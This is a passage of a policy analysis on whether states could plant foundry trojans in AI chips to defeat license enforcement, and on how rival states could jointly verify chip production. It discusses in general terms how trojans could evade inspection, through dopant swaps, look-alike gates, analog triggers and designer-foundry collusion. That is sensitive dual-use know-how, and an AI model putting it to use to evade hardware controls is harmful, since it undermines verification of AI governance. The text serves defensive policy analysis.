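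The H20 dispute matters for licensing mostly because of the suspicion it raised. An outside authority really could stop a chip with license enforcement, and every buyer would know that. CSIS compares the dispute with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an NSA-backed encryption chip that gave the US government access to users' keys. The government announced this feature, so the chip was not a trojan, but foreign competitors used it to advertise their own products as more private. A state that found a real foundry trojan in a licensed AI chip might have trouble convincing others, because they would already have heard similar accusations without proof.

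### Sorting the cases

The strength of the evidence falls as the alleged change gets closer to the circuits of a die.

| Case | Where the change entered | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow embassy typewriters | After manufacture | Confirmed; the victim found the devices |
| NSA interception of shipments | In transit | Strong; the agency's own documents |
| Lebanon pagers | Battery packs in a product sold through fronts | Confirmed; Israel acknowledged the operation |
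| Crypto AG | Design, by a company the agencies owned | Confirmed; internal CIA history and Swiss inquiry |
| NSA access to encryption chips | Possibly design, or no change at all | Documents show access, but not the method |
| Actel ProASIC3 | Design | The access is real; its purpose is disputed |
| Supermicro | Circuit board, during manufacture | Unproven; anonymous and second-hand accounts |
| Syrian radar | Inside a processor | Rumor |
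| Nvidia H20 | Design, according to the accusation | No public evidence; Nvidia denies it |

No confirmed case involves a foundry secretly changing another company's layout. The confirmed cases do make it credible that a state would try, since states have spent years and a great deal of money corrupting equipment before it reached its users. The evidence that it is technically feasible comes from laboratory trojans such as A2, which researchers put into their own chips.

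### How much does the absence of cases prove?

The absence of evidence counts heavily against the Supermicro story as Bloomberg first told it. The alleged chips were on the surface of the boards, where an expert could find them without destroying anything, and almost 30 companies had supposedly received them. Wood predicted in 2018 that any evidence would appear very soon, because so many people were examining their servers. According to DCD, Bloomberg claimed that officials left many of the altered servers in place to avoid alerting China. That could explain the government's silence, but it doesn't explain why no private owner has come forward since.

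Suppose someone had thought in 2018 that the story had an even chance of being true, and that if it was, an altered board had a 90 percent chance of becoming public by now. After eight years without one, the probability would be

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 percent.

A narrower claim, that spies altered a few boards for one government customer, would lose much less credibility because far fewer people could have found the altered boards.

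A foundry trojan could stay hidden more easily. The public would learn of one from an inspection only if someone examined an affected chip closely enough, detected the change and recognized it as deliberate, and the victim then published the finding. Buyers seldom take advanced chips apart, and imaging may miss some kinds of change. The Actel dispute shows how hard it can be to establish that a change is deliberate. A company might keep quiet to protect its sales, and an intelligence agency might do so to watch the trojan or feed it false information.

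If these steps had chances of 20, 50, 50 and 50 percent, only 2.5 percent of foundry trojans would become public. These percentages are guesses, but they help show how much the lack of a publicly known case can rule out. If there had been k such trojans, each with an independent 2.5 percent chance of exposure, the chance that none became public would be 0.975^k.

| Foundry trojans that states have inserted | Chance that none is public |
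|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 8% |

On these assumptions, the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that the practice is not common, but it barely changes the probability that a state has done it once or twice. Someone who initially put the chance of a single case at 20 percent would lower it only to 19.6 percent.

That calculation covers only inspections, but most of the confirmed cases came to light in other ways. Snowden leaked the interception documents, journalists obtained the CIA's history of Crypto AG, and the pagers exploded. Only the typewriters were discovered because the victim examined its own equipment. An insider can reveal a trojan however well it is hidden from a microscope, so the lack of known cases is somewhat stronger evidence that states haven't planted trojans at fabrication than the difficulty of imaging suggests. The public pages of the NSA's implant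 catalog, for instance, describe many devices added to finished equipment but none that a foundry had put into another company's die.

Leaks can take a long time, though. The CIA's ownership of Crypto AG stayed secret for half a century, even though newspapers published suspicions about the company in the 1990s. A trojan in a license check would need to stay secret for much less time, because it would lose most of its value once the chips were too old for advanced AI work.

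## Which states have the access, and would this route be worth it?

Taiwan has the best access to AI chip factories but little reason to defeat licensing. China has a clear reason, but it hosts almost none of the factories that make the leading chips, and so far it has obtained restricted chips by much simpler methods. The United States hosts most of the chip designers and might want to defeat licensing if other governments gained a veto over its chips.

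### Who makes leading AI chips, and where

By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Four of the five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are American, and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and is investing heavily in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

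| Stage | Main companies | Main location | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Nvidia: about half of all AI chips sold |
| Processor die | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of advanced fabrication |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea for the first two | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most leading AI chips |
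| Huawei's separate supply chain | Huawei and its suppliers | China | About 6% of AI chips in 2025 |

Epoch AI's 90 percent figure is an estimate for the most advanced processes. Across all kinds of chips, TSMC had 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026).

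High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The shares in the table are second-quarter estimates from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101 percent. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein used export statistics to estimate Samsung's third-quarter revenue from this memory at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. According to the same statistics, 22 percent of South Korea's September exports of this memory went to Malaysia, so some packaging may take place outside Taiwan, although the figures don't show what the memory was for.

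Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. If a foundry altered the masks for a whole generation of chips, most of the altered chips would go to American data centers, where the designer could easily get some to take apart.

### What each host could reach

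Taiwan hosts both the foundry and the main packaging plants. At the foundry, a dishonest team could alter the license circuit. A packaging plant cannot alter the processor die, but it could add or replace a component, or change the wiring of the interposer, the thin layer of silicon that connects the die to its memory (Epoch AI).

Such changes could defeat a license check that relied on parts outside the processor die, such as a separate guarantee processor in the same package. They would do little against Petrie's security blocks, which are on the die.

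South Korea's memory makers have even less access to the license check. Each memory stack has a base die, a logic chip at the bottom that passes data to and from the processor. An altered base die could copy or corrupt data, but it couldn't make the processor run without a license. It could more easily stop a rival's chips from working, but that wouldn't get around the licensing.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers of a chip. The Dutch government can therefore influence who can build an advanced factory, but not the patterns the factory prints. The United States will have more direct access to fabrication as TSMC expands in Arizona.

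### Orders, insiders and altered files

The government of the country where a foundry operates could order it to cooperate. The engineers inserting the trojan would then have the layout, the foundry's software and enough time to study the circuit, and they could coordinate the change with mask making and testing. A foreign government cannot give such an order. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organizations to assist with intelligence work, but it gives China little help with factories in Taiwan.

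An order also means more people know the secret. If each person who knows has a 0.5 percent chance per year of revealing it, a group of 5 would have an 88 percent chance of keeping the secret for five years (0.995^25), and a group of 50 would have a 29 percent chance (0.995^250). The leak rate is a guess, and a government could lower it with threats or rewards. It would still have to keep the group small, even though a complicated alteration needs many specialists.

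A state without a foundry could recruit insiders at someone else's. Perez and Pagliarini inserted a trojan in 71 minutes, which suggests that one employee could do much of the work, but that person would also need to know which wires matter and avoid the foundry's own checks. A recruit at the design company could supply the missing information, but would add a second person who might reveal the operation.

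Smuggling cases show that people in the industry will break the law to supply Chinese customers. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and Supermicro employees, with illegally selling AI servers to China, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). None of them is accused of altering a chip. Altering a processor takes much more skill than reselling a server, and the trojan has to stay secret for years, while a smuggler's work ends when the goods arrive.

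Hackers might instead change the layout file on its way to the foundry, without anyone's cooperation. The designer can prevent this with a digital signature that the foundry checks on arrival, unless the hackers alter the file before the designer signs it. The designer would find it harder to check the file that the foundry later sends to a mask shop, because the foundry has already made its own edits. The foundry could sign that file, though, and an honest foundry can compare the masks with its records. Hackers would also need to have the trojan finished by the time the file was sent.

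### Which parties would have to collude

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates the threat of a trojan from 0 to 10 for different combinations of dishonest parties. The parties it considers are the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator, who combines the designer's circuits with blocks from other companies.

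| Parties working together | Severity |
|---|---|
| Designer, integrator and manufacturer | 10 |
| Designer and integrator | 8 |
| Designer and manufacturer | Below 8 |
| Integrator and manufacturer | 6 |

The scores only rank the combinations, so the gap between 8 and 6 has no fixed meaning. Removing the designer lowers the score most because the designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a very rare trigger. Rekhi and colleagues consider the manufacturer weaker because it has to add hardware to a finished layout, which makes the trojan easier to detect. This disadvantage is smaller for trojans that use swapped dopants or look-alike gates, which add nothing to the layout.

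For licensing, the combination of designer and manufacturer may deserve a higher rank than NIST gives it. An insider at the design company could point out the license circuit, and the foundry could then change it without leaving a trace in the layout file, so a design review would not catch the trojan.

Testers matter too, although they can't insert a trojan. Rekhi and colleagues call testing a critical stage because that is where someone would catch one. If the testers were complicit, they could approve a permanently unlocked chip, and the foundry wouldn't need to build a trigger. But anyone else who ran the chip without a license would discover that it was unlocked.

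In the white paper's second example, on logic locking, the most dangerous combination is the integrator, manufacturer, tester and user, because the user supplies the working chip that the SAT attack needs. A state that hosts a foundry and buys the chips would be both manufacturer and user.

American companies are better placed to insert a trojan than Taiwanese ones, according to NIST's ranking, because they control design and integration. If an agreement gave several governments a say over licenses, China would have at least as much reason to examine the American design as the Taiwanese factory. China has access to every stage of making Huawei's chips, but if it were willing to cheat openly there, it could leave out the license check instead of inserting a trojan.

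### How restricted chips reach China

Some restricted chips reach China legally. Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has been able to approve, case by case, sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. Some of these companies have leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which relays the investigation. US rules generally let Chinese customers rent computing power abroad until November 2026. The Commerce Department then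 began requiring licenses for chips bound for data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant amounts of computing power.

Other chips reach China through smugglers. The largest US case began in March, when prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false documents, a front company for the real buyers, and dummy servers to deceive inspectors. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty in what *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) calls a $2.5 billion scheme. Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges.

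EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the inspectors saw nonworking units because the real ones had already gone to China. That December, a recording captured Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Inspectors choosing chips for dissection would face the same risk of swapped labels.

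In October, prosecutors charged a California businessman with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through other countries. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), the FBI alleges that he sold the equipment to the Chinese government. If that is true, China, the state most often suspected of wanting a trojan, has already been buying smuggled chips.

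Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's total, and 66 times the 10,000-chip threshold for which Petrie designed the off-switch.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first started with court cases and press reports, which describe chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s leaving legitimate channels. Adjusting that figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI's assumption that about 25 percent is detected is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

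Trade records offer separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips.

Chips that smugglers have already delivered keep running after the smugglers are caught, because they need no license. License enforcement would change this only for new chips. The roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would still work without a license. Since a generation of AI chips stays useful for several years, these older chips would remain a substitute for licensed ones for some time after the licensed ones went on sale.

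### Producing unlicensed chips, or seizing a plant

A state can avoid foreign licenses by making its own chips. China does this through Huawei, though on a much smaller scale than its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls make it harder for China to obtain chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

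Front companies could order unlicensed chips from a foreign foundry, but that is getting harder. US rules treat certain advanced chips made for an unapproved designer as restricted unless the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise. A November 2026 rule left fewer ways to show this (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

A state that hosts a foundry could secretly make extra chips with no working license check and keep them all. These chips would never go through the authority's tests, so they would need no trigger, and no foreign customer would have one to take apart. The state would still need memory and packaging for them, and would have to account for the wafers and machine time. But a state that wanted chips only for itself might find this easier than hiding a trojan in every customer's chips.

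A state that openly seized a plant would not need secrecy, but it would get fewer usable chips than it might expect. Processor dies are ready about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so the state would capture several months of unfinished chips, all with license checks built in. To make chips without the check, it would need new masks, the foundry's staff and continued supplies from abroad, which other governments would probably cut off. Seizing TSMC's plants in Taiwan would also mean war for China.

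If a chip checks its license in firmware, a state with influence over the vendor could instead have the vendor sign firmware that skips the check.

| Route | Chips it could provide | Need for secrecy | Would they run without licenses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | Up to 1 million under the January 2026 rule | None | Only chips without license enforcement |
| Smuggling | Equal to about 660,000 H100s through 2025 | Until delivery | Only chips without license enforcement |
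| Own production | Limited by factories and memory | None | Yes |
| Secret extra production | Limited by the host's spare capacity | As long as production continues | Yes |
| Seizing a plant | Few, unless the plant keeps running | None | Only new ones made without the check |
| Foundry trojan | Up to everything the state can buy of that generation | For years | Yes, if the trojan works |

### What discovery would cost

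A host state would risk its foundry's business. TSMC had revenue of $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $187 billion at an annual rate (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Customers who learned that TSMC had altered their chips would want to leave and would have a strong reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up. Few could leave quickly, because TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced fabrication.

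To compare a trojan with its alternatives, let N be the number of chips it would unlock, s the chance that it works, and m the extra amount per chip that the state would pay to get equivalent computing power another way. Let d be the chance of discovery and C its cost. Ignoring the cost of developing the trojan, the state comes out ahead if

sNm > dC.

Epoch AI puts the H100's release price at $34,000 and says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. So m is about $17,000 to $34,000, as long as smugglers can supply chips without license checks. Suppose discovery would cost TSMC a tenth of a year's revenue, or $18.7 billion, and the trojan has a 20 percent chance of working.

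| Chips unlocked | Expected saving | Chance of discovery that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.34–0.68 billion | 2–4% |
| 1 million | $3.4–6.8 billion | 18–36% |

A trojan in a small number of chips would not be worth the risk for the host. One that unlocked a million might be, but the authority would then have a million altered chips to sample from. All the inputs to this calculation except the prices and TSMC's revenue are guesses, and it leaves out damage to diplomatic relations.

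Those costs could be high, especially for a state that depends on American protection, as Taiwan does. The United States already threatens countries that merely tolerate evasion of its chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which sets out the November rule, lists import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower export-control status among the possible consequences. A government caught altering chips could expect a response at least as strong.

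The risks are different for a state that recruits insiders at a foreign foundry. If China did this in Taiwan, TSMC and Taiwan would bear most of the commercial loss. China would risk sanctions and the loss of its legal supply of chips, but it would have less to lose if other governments had already cut off that supply. A foundry's interest in its reputation therefore protects customers better against an order from the host government than against insiders recruited by a foreign state.

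### When a trojan would become attractive

In late 2026 such a trojan would be useless, because there are no licensed AI chips to unlock. Even if licensing began soon, a state could rely on older chips, smuggling and rented computing power for several years. These options require no knowledge of the license circuit and can provide computing power immediately. A trojan, by contrast, has to be ready before the foundry makes the masks, and the first altered chips would ship at least four months after the dies were finished.

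Once all useful chips need licenses, other governments could switch off a state's smuggled chips too. If the state instead lawfully bought chips with a trojan, it would have a reserve that other governments couldn't switch off. It might want this reserve as insurance even if it had no immediate plan to break the agreement.

This route would become more attractive as a state's alternatives disappeared. In the formula, m would rise from a smuggler's markup to the full value of computing power that no other government can switch off, which in a military crisis could be far more than the price of a chip. For the alternatives to disappear, licenses would have to be enforced on nearly all chips good enough for advanced AI, controls on smuggling and rented computing power would have to be effective, and the state would have to produce too few chips of its own. The November rule, which also requires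 export licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (with an exception for American companies), is a step in that direction.

The state would also need help inside the foundry, enough knowledge of the license circuit, and a reasonable chance that inspectors would miss the change. Few states are likely to have all of these. Taiwan has the access but little reason to use it, and China could develop a motive but still lack access. The United States hosts the chip designers and a growing share of TSMC's factories, so it could have the access, and accepting a foreign veto over its own chips could give it a motive.

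Governments therefore need to improve export controls and foundry security together. Closing smuggling routes without monitoring the foundry would make a trojan more valuable but no harder to insert.

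## Could rival states verify chip production together?

Rival states could make a foundry trojan much harder to hide by monitoring every stage of production together, but no chip plant is known to operate this way. Proposals for joint monitoring assume that nobody trusts the state hosting the plant. Some also assume that nobody trusts the chip's designer or the other inspectors, so each party needs evidence it can check for itself.

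| Step | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint review of the design | A backdoor from the designer or a supplier | Anything the foundry changes later |
| Sealed record of the layout file | A swapped or edited file | A trojan already in the file |
| Inspectors and cameras in the plant | Unrecorded masks, extra production, diverted chips | A change in a pattern that nobody measures |
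| Random selection of chips | An attempt to hand over only clean chips | Any change that the later examination cannot detect |
| Imaging in separate laboratories | Circuits that differ from the record | Changes that do not show in the images |

### Agreeing on a design

If the parties distrust the designer as well as the foundry, they also have to check the layout file for backdoors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two ways to compare a layout with its source code. Reviewers can extract the circuit from the layout, or they can rerun the design software and see whether it produces the same layout. Rerunning the software for one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

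For a small circuit such as a license check, reviewers could also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the circuit meets its specification for every possible input. This would rule out a digital trigger that tests would never activate, but not an analog trigger like A2's, which does not appear in the circuit's logic. The 2025 paper calls formal verification labor-intensive and predicts that AI will reduce the work. AI systems have since become far better at writing machine-checked proofs.

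Some weaknesses look like ordinary engineering decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, part of the flexHEG proposal for a separate guarantee processor, cites the suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. It therefore recommends that designers justify each choice to reviewers from rival states. It favors open designs, such as the OpenTitan and Caliptra security modules, over commercial ones, because commercial makers are usually in a hurry and their buyers can't judge security well. If suspicion remains, the parties could design the part together from scratch.

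Openness also lets outsiders look for flaws. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest bug bounties, cash prizes for anyone who finds a flaw. The prizes would have to be much larger than usual. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, companies that run such programs rarely pay more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw, far less than a million unlicensed chips would be worth to a state.

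If states cannot agree on one design, each bloc could make its own. In a two-bloc version of flexHEG's redundant processors, the device would contain one processor from each bloc and lock if their outputs differed, so either bloc could lock it. Nested enclosures made by different blocs would protect the part that compares the outputs.

### A record nobody can quietly change

Once the parties approve a layout file, they can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Each party signs and keeps the hash. The designer can keep the file until an inspection, when inspectors can use the hash to check whether the file is still the approved version.

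The chip industry is already interested in such records for commercial reasons. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), from the trade association SEMI, describes a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD on using signatures and hashes to link design files, manufacturing data and finished chips.

One hash is not enough to guard against a foundry trojan, because the foundry legitimately edits the layout file before making masks. The parties would need a second hash for the edited version and a way to confirm that the edits were harmless. They could simulate what the edited shapes would print and compare the result with the approved layout, but an accurate simulation requires details of the foundry's process.

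In *Fab Forensics*, Bloom, Narahari and Simha proposed logging information about the fabrication process and printing it on the chips, where an examiner could read it later. This would help an honest foundry show what it had done, but a dishonest one could print a false log unless inspectors had witnessed the entries.

### Inside the plant

Inspectors would have few plants to cover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung among the handful of companies that make cutting-edge chips, and suggests monitoring their output through design files or independent teardowns. The paper's aim is to stop AI chips from improving, but inspectors looking for trojans would need much the same access.

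*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* has the most detailed plan for securing a plant. One person from each major bloc would be on site at all times, with cameras, strict access controls and staff background checks. Manufacturing machines might be locked to the approved design until an international representative authorized another. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and parts would travel between sites in packaging that shows if anyone has opened it.

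*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites two precedents for the cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material when no inspector is present, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a chip plant, a camera could show who handled a mask and which machine it went into, but not whether a few of the billions of shapes on the mask were wrong.

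Inspectors would therefore need to check the masks too. Mask makers already compare masks with their files to find defects, and the patterns are typically four times larger than on the chip. This check leaves the mask usable and should also reveal many dopant swaps, which are hard to see in a finished chip, because the foundry uses masks to control where the dopants go. The foundry could still switch masks after the check, but the cameras would help guard against that.

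*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors take some chips midway through production. They could then photograph the transistors before layers of wiring cover them. They would also need finished chips to catch anything the foundry changed later.

### Choosing chips and comparing images

The flexHEG plan would subject about one finished device in 1,000 to extensive testing, with full imaging for only some of those. If a foundry had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

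1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent.

Petrie designed the off-switch for a threshold of 10,000 altered devices. If a production run of a million chips contained that many, a random sample of 1,000 would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of including at least one. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the sample would be worth $34 million, a modest share of the run's value, and inspectors would not have to destroy all of it.

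The plan also sends chips to randomly chosen test sites and gives each customer a random assortment, so that a state could not arrange to receive an altered batch. This would not stop a trojan in the masks, because every chip made with them would contain it.

Each side could take its own random sample, image it in its own laboratory and check the other side's findings on its own chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, so that technicians can expose and photograph all the layers at once. But no laboratory would notice a swap between gates that look the same in the images, such as the gates Dorschel and colleagues found.

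### Assurance tiers and neutral inspectors

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which Aytunç Ilhan and colleagues published through Oxford in April 2026, is about how to combine such measures. Its threat model covers design through manufacturing and highlights the attacks with the greatest impact. According to Ilhan's profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ilhan developed a threat model for advanced AI chips during a research fellowship and now works at ASML on systems for controlling high-volume chip production.

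Because no single countermeasure is enough, the study recommends several layers of defense. The layers add more protection if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss a trojan 30 percent of the time, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it 2.7 percent of the time. But if all three compare the chip with a layout file that already contains the trojan, they will all miss it.

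Fully checking every chip would be too expensive, so Ilhan and colleagues propose tiers of assurance, with the strictest for the products and steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. In a licensing scheme, the top tier would presumably include the masks for any die with a license circuit and the step that loads the authorizer's keys. Memory chips could be in a lower tier, since altering one would not let a processor run without a license.

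One proposed answer to the industry's secrecy is to have neutral third parties verify chip production and to share data in ways that protect privacy. A neutral authority could see records that TSMC would never show a Chinese inspector, and tell the parties only whether a chip had passed. The parties would then have to trust the authority, and even a nominally neutral one can be compromised. Crypto AG, an encryption company based in neutral Switzerland, was secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence. As a safeguard, the flexHEG plan would let member states staff or monitor the international verification body, carry out their own inspections, or both.

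### How soon could this work?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives rough estimates of how feasible each mechanism is and how long it would take to develop. The estimates assume strong political will and an adversary with a state's resources.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of chip plants | High | Under 1 year |
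| Intelligence gathering on unregistered chip plants | High | Under 1 year |
| Tracking of raw materials and components | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Firmware licenses on current chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| A data center that rival states both trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

Harack and colleagues are much less optimistic about advanced chips, which they consider very difficult to verify unless the parties build them cooperatively. They doubt that firms and governments would allow that. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so clean results from dozens of chips would not guarantee that the next one was clean.

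The two reports disagree less than this suggests, because the high rating is for visits, cameras, staff interviews and inventory checks, which can establish how many chips a plant makes and where they go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the search for backdoors as a separate task and proposes giving it to a small group of experts from each country.

Harack and colleagues' point about identical chips also matters less for licensing than for some other uses. They acknowledge that random inspection may work well when a cheater has to alter many chips, as a state trying to defeat licensing would.

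### Foundry trade secrets

Leading foundries and designers stay ahead partly through trade secrets, which their governments treat as a matter of national security. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" against any joint verification that would reveal these secrets.

Rivals can already learn some of the secrets that inspection would expose. Companies routinely take apart competitors' chips to look for patent infringement, so an inspector's images of a finished chip would reveal little that a rival couldn't learn by buying one. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, thieves have also reportedly taken much of the leading AI chip designs. Neither point applies to the foundry's process, including its machine settings and the corrections it makes to masks, which a rival can't work out from a finished chip.

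Cryptography could let states check some parts of a chip design without seeing them. *BlindMarket* (2026) presents a system that lets a buyer check the properties of a circuit block before paying for it, without the seller revealing the block or involving a third party. A license authority might use something similar to confirm that a secret design never runs without a valid license. This would verify the design but not the chip the foundry makes from it.

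Inspectors could also review only the license circuit, which would let the designer keep the rest of the processor secret. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a security module might be a decoy, so reviewers have to confirm that it is connected to the rest of the chip. For license enforcement, they would need to follow every path that could carry unlicensed work. In Petrie's design those paths run all over the die, so keeping more of the chip secret leaves more places for a bypass.

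This strengthens the case for a separate license processor, because the older plant that could make it would have fewer secrets to protect.

### Inspection tools that contain chips

Microscopes, cameras and the computers that analyze their images all contain chips, and a state might have tampered with those chips too. A compromised computer could replace an altered gate in an image with a picture of a normal one.

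This attack is harder than it sounds because a tampered microscope would have to locate the right spot on a chip that may not have existed when the microscope left its factory. Inspectors could use instruments older than the chip's design and keep them off the internet so that nobody could update them remotely. They could also secretly include test chips with known differences and check whether the system reported them.

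Separate laboratories also help, since each side can buy equipment from suppliers it trusts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, which would expose a backdoor unless the suppliers had coordinated. But few companies make the fastest microscopes. If both sides relied on ZEISS's 91-beam model, one compromised supplier could deceive them both, so they should recheck some areas on slower machines from other companies.

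The host, conversely, worries that the inspectors' cameras are spying on the plant. The same paper proposes that all parties use identical devices, with simple, open designs that both sides have examined. The host could scan each device, take a random few apart, and physically limit how much data the rest can send out.

### What inspectors could learn

An inspector who understands a license circuit well enough to approve it also knows where to attack it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that keeping the design secret would not solve this problem, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know how the system works anyway. Secrecy would mainly exclude independent researchers who might find flaws in the design.

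Sharing the circuit design for joint review would not by itself let an attacker forge licenses, since that still requires the private key. It could help a host state insert a trojan at the foundry, however, because the review would show that state which wires to look for. Openness therefore makes sense only together with strict checks on the masks and finished chips.

Copying is a smaller problem for the license circuit than for the AI processor around it, because the parties want everyone to use the circuit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes giving access only to the small expert group and requiring strong information security. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that states have accepted inspectors and video surveillance near sensitive uranium centrifuge designs, with many precautions. Those designs could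 help another country make material for a bomb, so the stakes were at least as high as they are for AI chips.

### Counting warheads and checking transistors

Most nuclear inspections involve counting and identifying objects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists counting the reentry vehicles that carry warheads on missiles, counting the weapons on bombers, and confirming that a country has converted or destroyed a weapon system. A violation is usually an extra object or one in the wrong place. A trojan changes neither the number of AI chips nor their location, so the inspector has to check whether any of a chip's 80 billion transistors, or the wiring between them, differs from the design.

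There are also far more AI chips than nuclear warheads. Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, while nuclear powers have thousands of warheads. One altered set of masks could let a whole generation of chips evade licensing, whereas a hidden warhead adds only one weapon to an arsenal.

Chip inspectors have some advantages over warhead inspectors. They can dissect chips, and the plant can make more, whereas no state would let a rival take its warheads apart. They also need only a few samples to look for a mask change.

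The closest nuclear parallel is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which American inspectors monitored missiles leaving a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. One permitted missile closely resembled a banned one, but the difference was large enough for inspectors to detect through the wall of a rail car with an X-ray scanner.

Harack and colleagues credit the treaty's success to this kind of purpose-built equipment, which engineers had begun developing years before the two governments signed. American and Soviet technical teams also worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. A trial for chips could start without a treaty, at one willing foundry. Under the flexHEG plan, intelligence agencies would try to get altered chips past the inspectors and would be rewarded if they succeeded.
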